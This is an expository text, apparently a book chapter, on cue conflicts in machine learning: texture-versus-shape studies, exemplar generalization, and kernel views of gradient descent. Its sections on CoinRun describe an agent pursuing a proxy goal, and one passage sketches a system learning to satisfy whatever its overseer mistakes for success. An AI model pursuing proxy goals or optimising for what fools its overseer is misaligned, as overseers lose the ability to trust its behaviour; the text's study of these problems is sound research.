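The paint shop can measure how far its paint has drifted because only the shade changes between batches. In photographs of animals, the outline, fur, colouring and background usually change together. A network can learn to label such photographs from any of these features, and we can't tell which it uses from its accuracy on similar photographs. Researchers therefore test networks with *cue conflicts*, items in which features that always went together in training point to different categories. The red triangle was a simple cue conflict, and either answer fit the training labels.

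### A cat with elephant skin

The best-known cue-conflict images come from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), which studied how convolutional neural networks (CNNs) recognise objects. CNNs apply the same small filters all over an image. The networks in the study had been trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories.

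The researchers began with images from 16 everyday categories: 160 photographs of objects on a white background and 48 images of textures, such as elephant skin or rows of bottles. They combined them by *style transfer*, in which a program adjusts an image until it has roughly the layout of one picture and the surface patterns of another. The program measures layout by which features a network detects at each position, and it measures surface patterns by which features tend to occur together anywhere in the picture. This produced 1,280 images, including a cat covered in elephant skin. All four networks had classified the original objects and textures correctly, so a network that called this cat an elephant had recognised the cat in the original photograph.

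People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and then chose one of the 16 categories. The instructions said there was no right or wrong answer. The table shows how often answers matched each cue, excluding those that matched neither.

| Observer | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

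These networks date from 2012 to 2015, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest. But the study also suggests why a network might be able to recognise objects without using their overall shape. One of the networks tested could use only patches of nine by nine pixels, with no information about how they fitted together, yet its top five guesses included the correct ImageNet label for 70% of photographs.

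### Removing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the conclusion that CNNs prefer texture. They point out that the texture images also contained colours and pieces of outline. Style transfer had spread the texture across the background as well as the object, so a network that adds up local evidence received far more of it for the texture's category. People had answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

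The objection about backgrounds has experimental support. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the texture from the backgrounds of the test images raised the shape scores of ordinary networks about as much as special training against texture had raised them on the original test. A score that changes so much when only the background changes is a poor measure of how well a network represents an object's shape.

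Burgert and colleagues instead used ordinary photographs and suppressed one cue at a time. To disrupt shape, they cut each photograph into 9 or 36 tiles and shuffled them. To reduce texture, they smoothed away fine detail with a filter that mostly preserves edges. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the altered images. The table shows the share of original accuracy each observer kept.

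| Observer | 9 tiles shuffled | 36 tiles shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ViT, a vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The second row doesn't fit the idea that a basic ResNet-50 recognises things by texture alone. Shuffling 36 tiles leaves the fine texture within each tile intact, yet the network lost almost three quarters of its accuracy. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it depends mostly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel, but they acknowledge that the tiles' straight edges may also have lowered its accuracy.

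The 80% in the same row is weaker evidence against a texture preference, because smoothing tests only whether a network needs texture, not whether it follows texture over shape when the two conflict. Suppose a network gives texture slightly more weight than shape but can identify a cat from either one alone. It will still recognise a cat whose fur has been smoothed away, and it will still classify a cat with elephant skin as an elephant.

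Later models rely much less on local detail. The two ResNet-50s have the same architecture, so the improvement from 28% to 62% came from training. CLIP, which learned by matching pictures with captions, came closest to people on every test except the one that removed colour.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found further problems with the original images. People often disagreed about which texture an image contained. Their agreement was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The shape share also doesn't measure how well a network recognises shapes or textures. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape share as one that identifies 80% and 20%.

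Their replacement test presents each cue in as pure a form as possible and records how high the network ranks the correct label among all its categories. On this test, texture accounts for 0.49 of a standard ResNet-50's combined sensitivity to shape and texture, whereas the older test gave texture a share of 0.77. All three sizes of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, showed a clear bias towards shape on the new test, but only one did on the old. The new test is probably a better measure of what a network can recognise, but because it presents the cues separately, it can't show directly which one would determine the network's answer if they conflicted.

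*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) examined models that join a vision network to a language model to produce text about images. It reports that these models don't simply inherit the vision network's preference between texture and shape, and that the wording of the prompt can shift the preference of some of them. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that using language to guide the training of vision networks also moved their preference towards shape. That result comes from a modified version of TinyImageNet, a small image collection, and from another set of images that mix one category's shape with another's texture.

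People's preference for shape isn't a general standard of correctness for any of these systems. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on aerial and satellite images, smoothing the texture hurt performance much more than it did for everyday photographs. A field can have almost any outline, so its texture is a sensible cue. Removing colour was especially harmful for most of the medical collections they tried.

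### Daxes and feps

A network might misclassify the elephant-skinned cat because it ignores shape, or because it compares the image with its training cases in every respect and the image resembles the elephants more. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) presents a protocol designed to separate these two tendencies.

In their illustration, green things are "daxes" and purple things are "feps", whatever their shape. The learner never sees a green circle during training and has to name one afterwards. The three conditions differ in which other combinations the learner sees. The last column, which isn't from their paper, applies Nosofsky's exemplar model with one example of each kind, equal feature weights and a sensitivity of 3.

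| Condition | Daxes | Feps | Chance of calling the green circle a dax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | green diamond | purple circle | 50% |
| Zero shot | green diamond | purple diamond | 82% |
| Partial exposure | green diamond | purple diamond, purple circle | 45% |

In the cue-conflict condition, colour and shape predict the label equally well, so the learner's answer shows which feature it favours. In the zero-shot condition, every training item is a diamond, so only colour can separate the labels. The partial-exposure condition adds a purple circle, which shows that feps can be diamonds or circles. Someone looking for the simplest rule concludes that shape doesn't determine the label and still calls the green circle a dax.

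The extra example makes an exemplar model less likely to answer correctly, even though the example is correctly labelled and widens the range of known features. The purple circle has the same shape as the green circle, so it adds to the total similarity for "fep". The total for "dax" stays the same, so the chance of the right answer drops from 82% to 45%. If the learner sees as many daxes as feps, as in the researchers' experiments, the chance is 62%, still lower than before.

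Dasgupta and colleagues define two measures, both based on accuracy for the missing combination:

- *Feature-level bias* is accuracy in the cue-conflict condition minus 0.5.
- *Exemplar bias* is accuracy in the zero-shot condition minus accuracy under partial exposure.

A learner that follows a single rule should score about zero on exemplar bias. In the cue-conflict condition, "accuracy" means only agreement with the feature the researchers had in mind.

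The first test of the protocol used points in a plane, where neither feature was easier to use. A linear model, which can only draw a straight boundary, had no exemplar bias. Gaussian processes, which predict from similarity to the training points, had a strong one. Neural networks fell in between, and the smallest behaved more like the linear model than the larger ones did.

In the next test, the network had to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and the irrelevant feature was whether a review contained the word "film". Accuracy was 84% in the zero-shot condition but 30.1% under partial exposure, which gives an exemplar bias of 0.54. In the cue-conflict condition accuracy was 19.7%, so the network mostly relied on the word rather than the reviewer's opinion.

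Photographs of celebrities gave a similar result. In one test, networks learned to identify men from training photographs that included no blond men. They correctly identified 75% of blond men if they had seen no blond people in training, but 60% if they had seen blond women. Across six pairs of features, exemplar bias tended to be larger when the irrelevant feature was easier to learn than the relevant one, but it was still above zero when the two were equally easy.

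Correlation between the features might explain these results, since under partial exposure every circle is a fep. Dasgupta and colleagues tried other mixtures of examples with the same correlation, 0.58, and the networks did almost as well as in the zero-shot condition. But when the labels are balanced, partial exposure is the only mixture with that correlation that contains no examples of the tested combination. The others all include some, the equivalent of green circles, and it's not surprising that these helped. The comparison shows that correlation alone doesn't determine what a network will do, but it is weaker evidence that a preference for exemplars explains the remaining difference.

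### Why one cue wins

A network might favour a cue partly because it is easy to extract. Suppose a network's score is a weighted sum of two inputs, colour and shape, which always agree in training, and the values for colour are three times as large. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input. If both weights start at zero, the weight on colour will always be three times the weight on shape, so colour will contribute nine times as much to the score. The network will then follow colour whenever the two conflict, even though shape predicted the training labels just as well. The network that read film reviews is a realistic example, since detecting one word is much easier than working out what a reviewer thinks.

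A network can also favour a cue because the rule for using it is simpler. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) tested this with pairs of small pictures. In training, a handwritten 0 always came with a car and a handwritten 1 with a truck. A few strokes distinguish the digits, while cars and trucks vary in colour, angle and background. The researchers then paired the pictures at random and counted an answer as correct if it matched the vehicle. A network trained in the ordinary way did no better than guessing, as would a network that looked only at the digit. The digits are presumably also easier to extract, so the experiment can't fully separate the simplicity of the rule from the ease of extracting the cue.

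The order of learning should, in theory, matter too. With a standard loss, the size of each adjustment is proportional to how far the network's probability for the correct label falls short of 1. A network that hasn't learned anything gives each of two labels a probability of 0.5. Once it has learned to use colour and gives the correct label 0.99, the adjustments are one fiftieth as large, so they do little to make it start using shape. Direct evidence is harder to find. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) compares networks trained with and without images that imitate the development of human sight. But this training changes the content of the images as well as their order, so greater reliance on shape wouldn't show that order was responsible.

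The evidence is much better for *data augmentation*, which means training a network on altered copies of its images. Geirhos and colleagues replaced the surface patterns of every ImageNet photograph with the style of a randomly chosen painting. A photograph of a lemur kept its label and roughly its outline, but the fur might now look like brushstrokes. A ResNet-50 trained on these images classified the cue-conflict images by shape in 81% of its decisions, up from 22%. Part of that increase may reflect the test's flaws, but Kim and colleagues found on their newer test that training strategies meant to encourage the use of shape increased the preference for it.

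The paintings in effect supplied labels that the original photographs lacked, because a lemur shown without lemur fur was still labelled a lemur. Training on these labels suits a network meant to recognise animals in drawings, but not one meant to identify furs.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin, which is always at the far right. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test *reinforcement learning*, in which a program, called an agent, tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that lead to reward. In CoinRun, the agent is rewarded only for getting the coin.

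In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on this game and then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralization* because the agent keeps its abilities but appears to pursue something other than what its designers rewarded.

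The reward was correct, but on every training level it was exactly the same for "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end", just as the label was the same for "red" and "circle". Unlike in the red triangle case, CoinRun's designers had a definite purpose. They wanted the agent to collect coins, so running past one is a mistake, but the agent had no way to learn this from the training levels.

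An agent that goes to the right-hand end of the level might be heading for the wall there or just moving right. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. But the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall. So the agent's movements and its reward estimates generalized differently from the same training, and neither was based on the coin.

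Another test put colour and shape in conflict. An agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins wherever they were. This is an easy remedy for anyone who already suspects that the coin's position might matter, but it is less useful when nobody knows which two features have always gone together.

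### Asking a person which rule was meant

Another approach is to find several rules that fit the training cases and ask a person to choose between them. In a medical example from Lee and colleagues, many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung also show the drain that doctors use to treat it. A network can do well by detecting drains, but it will then miss untreated patients, whom doctors most need to find.

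Their method, DivDis, trains one network with two or more outputs, called heads. Each head has to predict the training labels correctly. The heads must also make statistically independent predictions on a second set of images, which needs no labels but must include new combinations of features. In symbols, training minimizes

(errors on labelled cases) + λ₁ × (mutual information between heads) + λ₂ × (deviation from the expected share of each label).

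Mutual information measures how well one head's answer predicts the other's. Suppose the training photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand, and the unlabelled photographs contain all four combinations equally often. If both heads classify by background, they always agree and the mutual information is 1 bit. It would also be 1 bit if one head always gave the opposite of the other's answer, so always disagreeing doesn't satisfy the method. If one head classifies by animal and the other by background, the mutual information is 0. A person can then choose between these two heads by labelling one photograph of a cow on sand.

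This worked well on photographs of birds, where the training images showed water birds only over water and land birds only over land. On the combination of bird and background where it was least accurate, DivDis was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary pair of separately trained networks. On this and a second task, DivDis with 4 extra labels also did better than two other methods with 128. With the digits and vehicles, one label was enough to pick the better head.

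DivDis did less well on a standard test with celebrity photographs, where it reached 55% on the hardest combination. A rival method reached 81% when the researchers tuned its settings for accuracy on that combination, but only 41% when they tuned them for average accuracy. DivDis also needs unlabelled images in which the features don't always occur together. If every cow in them is on grass and every camel on sand, two heads that label the animals correctly will agree on every image, leaving no disagreement for a person to resolve.

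In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied a similar idea to the video game. Their algorithm, ACE, belongs to the company Aligned AI. The agent first trained with the coin at the far right, then explored 50 levels without reward, with the coin elsewhere. From this, ACE produced two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. It showed a person a high-scoring image for each reward, and the person picked the one with the coin. The agent trained further with the chosen reward, then played 50,000 new levels.

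| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| ACE, pursuing the average of both rewards | 65.4% |
| ACE, after a person's choice | 71.7% |

The first row shows how often an agent gets the coin by accident, and standard training hardly improves on that rate. One answer from a person raised the rate by over 12 percentage points compared with standard training. But the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels, and the result comes from a company's own test of a secret algorithm on one game. Armstrong and colleagues describe it as a first step towards a full solution of goal misgeneralization, which is an ambitious claim for a method in which a person only chooses between two pictures.

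The person can choose the right rule only if the algorithm offers it. If the algorithm had offered "move right" and "go to the wall", either choice would have been wrong. Two heads may be enough for cows and camels, but a photograph of a real street has far more than two features that usually go together, and the number of possible rules grows quickly with the number of features.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a training method that doesn't require listing the rival rules. Regret is the difference between the reward an agent gets on a level and the most it could have got. An agent that always runs right has no regret when the coin is at the end and high regret when it is elsewhere. Training to reduce the largest regret will therefore concentrate on levels where the two rules lead to different behavior. This assumes that such levels are available before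 the agent is deployed and that the reward on them is reliable.

Both kinds of method depend on a person or other source that gives the right answer in unfamiliar cases. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that even labels that are always correct don't determine whether a system learns to give correct labels or the labels a human engineer would give. Suppose some of the coins in a game are counterfeit, and the overseer choosing between pictures can't tell. The goals "get a real coin" and "get whatever the overseer takes for a real coin" then agree whenever the overseer judges correctly, and when they disagree, the overseer will choose the wrong goal.

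## Trained networks as weighted sums of their training cases

An agent that runs past the coin seems to have learned a rule such as "go right". *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (Domingos, 2020) instead describes a trained network as, in effect, comparing each new input with all its training cases and adding up the results.

A *kernel* is a function that scores the similarity of two inputs, and a *kernel machine* predicts with a weighted sum of these scores over the training cases. The exemplar rule for the shells worked in much the same way, with e^(−d) as its kernel. A designer normally chooses the kernel before training, and so decides the respects in which inputs are compared. Domingos instead derives a kernel from the network and how it was trained. If he is right, training determines the respects that Goodman said a claim of similarity leaves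 unspecified.

### From one adjustment to a sum over cases

Suppose a network with d parameters, w₁ to w_d, gives an input x the output f(x). For each parameter, one can calculate how fast f(x) would change if that parameter increased slightly. The list of these d rates is the gradient of the output at x, written g(x) here. The *tangent kernel* of two inputs is the dot product of their gradients, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products:

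K(x, x′) = g(x) · g(x′).

The kernel for two inputs is large and positive if parameter changes that raise the output for one also raise the output for the other. If it is zero, adjusting the parameters to change one output doesn't affect the other, and if it is negative, raising one output lowers the other.

Let the training cases be x₁ to x_n, with correct answers y₁ to y_n, and let rᵢ = yᵢ − f(xᵢ) be the amount by which the output for case i is too low. If the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, and gradient descent takes extremely small steps, each parameter changes at the rate

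dwⱼ/dt = Σᵢ rᵢ · ∂f(xᵢ)/∂wⱼ.

Each training case pulls on each parameter in proportion to its own error and to how much the parameter affects its output. The output for a new input x changes because the parameters do. By the chain rule of calculus,

df(x)/dt = Σⱼ ∂f(x)/∂wⱼ · dwⱼ/dt = Σᵢ rᵢ K(x, xᵢ).

So at every moment of training, the output for x moves by a weighted sum over the training cases, with their current errors as weights. Adding up these movements from the start of training (time 0) to the end (time T) gives

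f_T(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ ∫ rᵢ(t) K_t(x, xᵢ) dt.

Here f₀ is the output of the untrained network, and K_t is the tangent kernel at time t. Domingos then defines the *path kernel*, P(x, xᵢ) = ∫ K_t(x, xᵢ) dt, which is the tangent kernel added up over the whole of training. He multiplies and divides each term by it to get

f_T(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ aᵢ P(x, xᵢ),

where aᵢ is the average of the error rᵢ over training, weighted by the tangent kernel. For other losses, the rate at which the loss falls as the output rises takes the place of rᵢ.

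The proof uses only the chain rule and integration, so it applies to any model that changes smoothly with its parameters, however many layers it has. The formula also holds for networks that generalize poorly, such as one trained on randomly assigned labels, so it can't by itself explain why some networks generalize well.

### A verdict that depends on units

The linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is simple enough to work through by hand. Its gradient with respect to the weights is the input itself, so the tangent kernel of two inputs is their dot product, which stays the same throughout training.

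Suppose both parameters start at zero, and the training cases are (1, 1) with the answer 1 and (−1, −1) with the answer −1. The two features always agree, as colour and form did in the example of the red triangle. The error on the first case starts at 1 and shrinks as e^(−4t), so it adds up to 0.25 over training, and the error on the second adds up to −0.25. The trained parameters are therefore

0.25 × (1, 1) − 0.25 × (−1, −1) = (0.5, 0.5).

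Domingos describes a network's parameters as a superposition of its training examples, and this model's parameters are literally a weighted sum of its two training cases. The model now gets both cases right. The new item (1, −1) has a dot product of zero with each of them, so the model outputs 0 for it.

Now suppose someone records the first feature in units half as large, which doubles its values. The training cases become (2, 1) and (−2, −1), and the new item becomes (2, −1). The table shows the effect of this change and of doubling the second feature's values instead.

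| Units | First training case | New item | Kernel between them | Weight of first case | Output for new item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| First feature doubled | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Second feature doubled | (1, 2) | (1, −2) | −3 | 0.1 | −0.6 |

The two training cases always contribute equally, because the second case's kernel and weight both have the opposite sign from the first's. In the second row, for example, each contributes 0.3.

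All three models reproduce their training answers perfectly. They give different answers for the new item because gradient descent relies more on the feature with the larger numbers, as it did with colour and shape earlier. The shell example had the same problem with millimetres, but there the collector could see the distance formula and might have thought about units. Someone training a linear model has not written down any measure of similarity, even though the choice of units has determined one.

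The formula is exact for linear regression with steps of ordinary size, as Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022) point out in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, so these figures do not depend on infinitely small steps.

### Kernels that stay fixed and kernels that move

The tangent kernel was already well known when Domingos wrote. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler had introduced it in 2018 to study networks with extremely wide layers. With suitable starting values, each parameter of such a network changes so little during training that the gradients hardly change either. In the limit of infinite width, training doesn't change the kernel at all, so one could compute it without any labels.

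Domingos's path kernel applies to networks of any width, and there the tangent kernel can change a lot. The smallest example has one layer after another: f(x) = a(u₁x₁ + u₂x₂), with parameters a, u₁ and u₂. Working out the gradients gives

K(x, x′) = a²(x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′) + (u₁x₁ + u₂x₂)(u₁x₁′ + u₂x₂′).

This network can be trained on the four inputs (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), with the first feature of each as the correct answer. If u₁ and u₂ start at zero, u₂ stays at zero because the second feature is useless for predicting the answers. The kernel at the end of training is a weighted sum of x₁x₁′ and x₂x₂′, and the weights depend on the starting value of a.

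| Starting value of a | Weight on first feature, before and after | Weight on second feature, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01, then 2.00 | 0.01, then 1.01 |
| 10 | 100, then 100.02 | 100, then 100.01 |

When a starts small, training gives the relevant feature about twice the weight of the irrelevant one in the kernel. When a starts large, a tiny change in u₁ is enough to fit the answers, and the kernel hardly changes, much as in a very wide network. Both networks learn the same function, but their kernels would still matter if they went on to learn something else, because the network that started with a small a would spread each new correction mainly along the first feature.

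A fixed kernel, which can't adjust to the labels, may predict no better than a linear model when items have many features. Sahraee-Ardakan, Emami and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Kernel Methods and Multi-layer Perceptrons Learn Linear Models in High Dimensions* for a large class of fixed kernels, including those of very wide, fully connected networks. Their proof assumes that the number of features grows in proportion to the number of training cases and that the data spread out in every direction.

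An example with 10,000 independent features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, shows why. The dot product of an item with itself, divided by 10,000, is about 1, but for two different items the result is nearly always between −0.03 and 0.03. A kernel of this class is a smooth function of that number, so it is almost a straight line over such a narrow range, even if it is very curved overall. Almost all pairs are therefore about equally similar, much as in the ugly duckling theorem, and only the linear part of their differences is left to learn from.

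Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues present this mainly as a warning to theorists who assume such data. Photographs are not spread evenly over all possible combinations of pixels, so the theorem doesn't show that fixed kernels fail on them. They also cite work with similar assumptions about data, but narrower networks, in which non-linear models do much better than linear ones.

### Weights that depend on the question

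In an ordinary kernel machine, each training case has one weight, which is the same for every new input. Domingos acknowledges that his weights depend on the new input x. The average error aᵢ changes with x because it counts errors more heavily from the times during training when x and xᵢ had a large tangent kernel.

Suppose the error on one training case is 1 during the first half of training and 0.1 during the second, and each half lasts one unit of time. Three new inputs have the following tangent kernels with that case.

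| New input | Kernel in first half | Kernel in second half | Path kernel | Contribution of the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Q | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| R | 2 | −2 | 0 | 1.8 |

P and Q are equally similar to the training case under the path kernel, yet the case contributes ten times as much to the output for P. The path kernel is zero for R, so Domingos's last step divides by zero, even though the case clearly affects the output. Both problems come only from rewriting the sum to look like a standard kernel machine. Courtois and colleagues recommend stopping before that step, at the integral, which is much easier to interpret. The integral implies that a training case has the most influence on inputs that resembled it while the network was still getting that case wrong.

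Nobody can calculate the path kernel before training, because it depends on every intermediate state of the network. It is a record of how similarity worked in one training run, whereas an ordinary kernel is a hypothesis about similarity that one can test on new cases. Another run with different starting values would produce a different path kernel.

### Steps of ordinary size

Real training takes steps of finite size, and the gradients change during each step. For example, if a model has one parameter, w, and its output is f = w², a step that moves w from 1 to 2 raises the output from 1 to 4, a change of 3. The gradient at the start is 2, so multiplying it by the step length of 1 predicts a change of only 2. The gradient rises to 4 by the end of the step, and using its average over the step, 3, gives the correct change.

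In *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) apply this correction to whole networks. They use the training cases' gradients from the start of each step, since those determined the parameter update, and average the new input's gradient along the straight line from the old parameters to the new ones. The resulting formula is exact, but it contains a separate kernel machine for each training step.

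The separate machines combine into one if the weights of the training cases stay the same throughout training. Bell and colleagues show that this holds for classifiers trained with the usual loss if the network's output is taken to be the logarithm of each label's probability. The loss on a case is minus the log-probability of the correct label, so it always falls by 1 when that log-probability rises by 1. The result is correct, but this choice of output moves the fading influence of cases the network already gets right from the weights into the kernel, because a label's log-probability becomes harder to raise as the network becomes sure of that label. The exact formula also requires the untrained network to give the same output for every input, which the researchers arrange by setting the last layer to zero.

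The formula matched the outputs of a small network, trained to separate three clusters of points in 100 dimensions, to within the computer's rounding error. For a second network, trained on the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, using only one gradient per training step, as earlier approximations did, gave visibly wrong predictions, while averaging 200 gradients per step gave a close match. The calculation requires saving the network after every step and computing a gradient for every training case at each one, which would take enormous computing resources for a large model.

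Most networks also use more complicated training methods than plain gradient descent. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, extend Domingos's formula to four of them:

- *Stochastic gradient descent* calculates each step from a random batch of training cases. The formula keeps its form.
- *Momentum* carries earlier steps forward with fading strength, so the kernel compares the new input's gradient now with a training case's gradient at earlier times.
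- *RMSprop* takes smaller steps for parameters whose gradients have recently been large, so those parameters count for less in the dot product.
- *Adam*, which combines momentum with this kind of rescaling, changes the kernel in both ways.

Their formulas describe the average output over many random runs, not the output of a particular network. The error is roughly proportional to the step size for the first three methods and to its square root for Adam. The theorems also require the network's output to vary smoothly with its parameters. This excludes networks built from ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative and are very common.

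Similarity therefore depends on the training method as well as on the data and the architecture. In the linear model with the first feature doubled, the gradient for w₁ is always twice the gradient for w₂, but an idealized RMSprop would cancel the difference by rescaling. Both parameters would then grow equally to 1/3. The model would fit the training cases just as well, but its output for the new item (2, −1) would be 0.33 instead of 0.6.

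### Whether networks learn new respects

Domingos concludes from his theorem that deep networks depend on predefined features, namely the gradients of a function that the designer chose, and that all gradient descent does is "select features from this space for use in the kernel". He is disputing the view, held by many researchers, that deep networks succeed because they discover new representations of their data.

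The designer chooses the formula for the gradients, but training sets the parameters in it. In the network with parameters a, u₁ and u₂, the designer's choice gave the two features equal weight, and training on the labels made one of them count for more. Someone who knew the architecture but not the labels could not have predicted which one.

Guo and colleagues show the same thing in larger networks. In one experiment, the points of one category lay on a circle of radius 1, and those of the other filled a disc inside it of radius about 0.9. The 100 training points closest to a given point were usually a mixture of both categories, because the disc nearly touched the circle. The researchers then found each point's 100 nearest neighbours according to the tangent kernel, adjusted to ignore the length of the gradients. As training went on, more and more of these neighbours shared the point's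 label.

Courtois and colleagues had used a similar arrangement with a much smaller disc, of radius 0.5. In their experiment, the kernel's neighbours after training were not very different from the ordinary nearest neighbours. The networks also differed, but it makes sense that labels change the kernel more when ordinary distance predicts them poorly.

Guo and colleagues compared ten images from each of the ten categories in MNIST, and did the same for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Before training, the kernel showed no clear pattern of categories. After training, similarity was high between images with the same label and close to zero between images with different labels. The researchers' theorems don't cover these networks, because they contain ReLU units, but one can still calculate the networks' tangent kernels and track how they change.

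The experiments count against Domingos's conclusion if "new" representations only have to differ from the ones a system started with in a way that depends on its training. A defender of Domingos could say that training merely found these similarities among the possibilities the architecture allowed, but that is true of every learner. A child who learns to attend to the necks of swans already had eyes and a brain that could register necks. If new representations had to lie outside what a system could ever compute, no system could learn any. Domingos's theorem is compatible with describing training either as finding existing possibilities or as learning new representations, since the path kernel adds up the tangent kernels, whatever they were.

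The trained kernels also do not show that the network has found the correct respects of similarity. We would expect high similarity between pictures with the same label in any network that has learned its training labels, including one that tells cows from camels by the grass in the background.

### Filling in a row of pixels

Domingos also thinks his result helps explain why networks often fail on inputs far from their training cases. Courtois and colleagues tested this idea with a task that has a simple correct procedure. The network sees the outline of a shape and has to fill in the inside. For a single row of pixels, one can go from left to right and switch between "outside" and "inside" at each mark, so that

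0 0 1 0 0 1 0 becomes 0 0 1 1 1 0 0.

After training on 10,000 outlines, a large image network filled in new shapes of the same kind, and its filled areas overlapped the correct ones by 99.8%. It also handled some shapes that would confuse a person. But on a more convoluted shape the overlap fell to 51%, so it can't have learned the general procedure for filling outlines.

They then designed a small network for single rows that could carry out the procedure exactly if its parameters had the right values. They trained it on 10,000 rows of 128 pixels with a fixed number of marks. The narrowest versions reached the right values only when they started very close to them, while versions with a width of at least 8 reached them every time. One of these wider versions, trained on rows with 10 marks, had an error of about one in ten million on rows with 20 marks. A slight change to the architecture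 stopped the network from learning the procedure at any width.

Courtois and colleagues take their results as evidence that a network learns only by similarity and so can't be relied on to extrapolate. The successful network raises a problem for this conclusion, because if networks that learn the general procedure and networks that don't can both be written as sums over training cases, that form doesn't explain the difference between them.

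Another of their experiments shows this under the conditions of Domingos's theorem, except that the training steps were finite. Each input was a row of 64 pixels with two marks, and a network had to decide whether the middle pixel lay between them. Ordinary distance does not help, because two rows that are equally far from a third can have different answers. After training on 1,024 rows by plain gradient descent, the network classified all 2,016 possible rows correctly. So the sum over training cases can amount to a general rule, at least on a small and well-sampled problem. With more than two marks, plain gradient descent was no longer as precise outside the training set, but Adam was.

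The formula is more informative about inputs that depend on parameters no training case has affected. Guo and colleagues trained a network of six ReLU units to reproduce the line y = 2x + 1, using inputs from 0 to 1.98. In one version, the sixth unit switched on only for inputs above 2, so it was off for every training case. Its gradient was always zero, and training never changed its parameters. For an input of 3, the unit switches on and adds an amount determined by its initial parameters. The version with this unit had a higher error on test inputs than one whose units were all active during training.

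They also trained a network on handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and found that its gradients formed clear clusters for those digits but not for 5 to 9. Another network, trained on all ten handwritten digits, recognized seven of the ten printed digits fairly well, but not 6, 7 or 9. Letters such as M and V had low similarity to all the digits. The researchers count this as a gap in extrapolation, but for the letters it seems right, since an M isn't a digit.

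A network's similarities don't always fade with distance in this way. Bell and colleagues found that their small network's kernel values grew with distance from the training data in most directions, and estimates based on the kernel became more confident. The same happens in the linear model, where the item (10, 10) has a dot product of 20 with the training case (1, 1), which has a dot product of only 2 with itself, and the model gives the distant item an output of 10. A high kernel value means that training on one input strongly changes the output for the other, so unlike the e^(−d) of exemplar models, it need not be highest when two items are identical.

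### Reading off the feature weights

The tangent kernel compares two inputs through thousands or billions of parameters, so it doesn't directly tell a person whether a network relies on colour or shape. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks and backpropagation-free machine learning models*, use gradients of a different kind. They ask how fast the output changes when each input feature changes, with the parameters held still. If h(x) is the list of these rates at x, their *average gradient outer product* is the table

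M = average over the training cases of h(x) h(x)ᵀ.

The entry in row j and column k is the average product of the rates for features j and k. On the diagonal, each feature's rate is multiplied by itself, so a feature has a large diagonal entry if the output is sensitive to it. For f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂, the rates are 3 and 1 everywhere, and M has the rows (9, 3) and (3, 1). One can use M to measure distance. If two items differ by p in the first feature and q in the second, their squared distance is

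9p² + 6pq + q² = (3p + q)².

Differences that leave the output unchanged, such as p = 1 and q = −3, then count for nothing.

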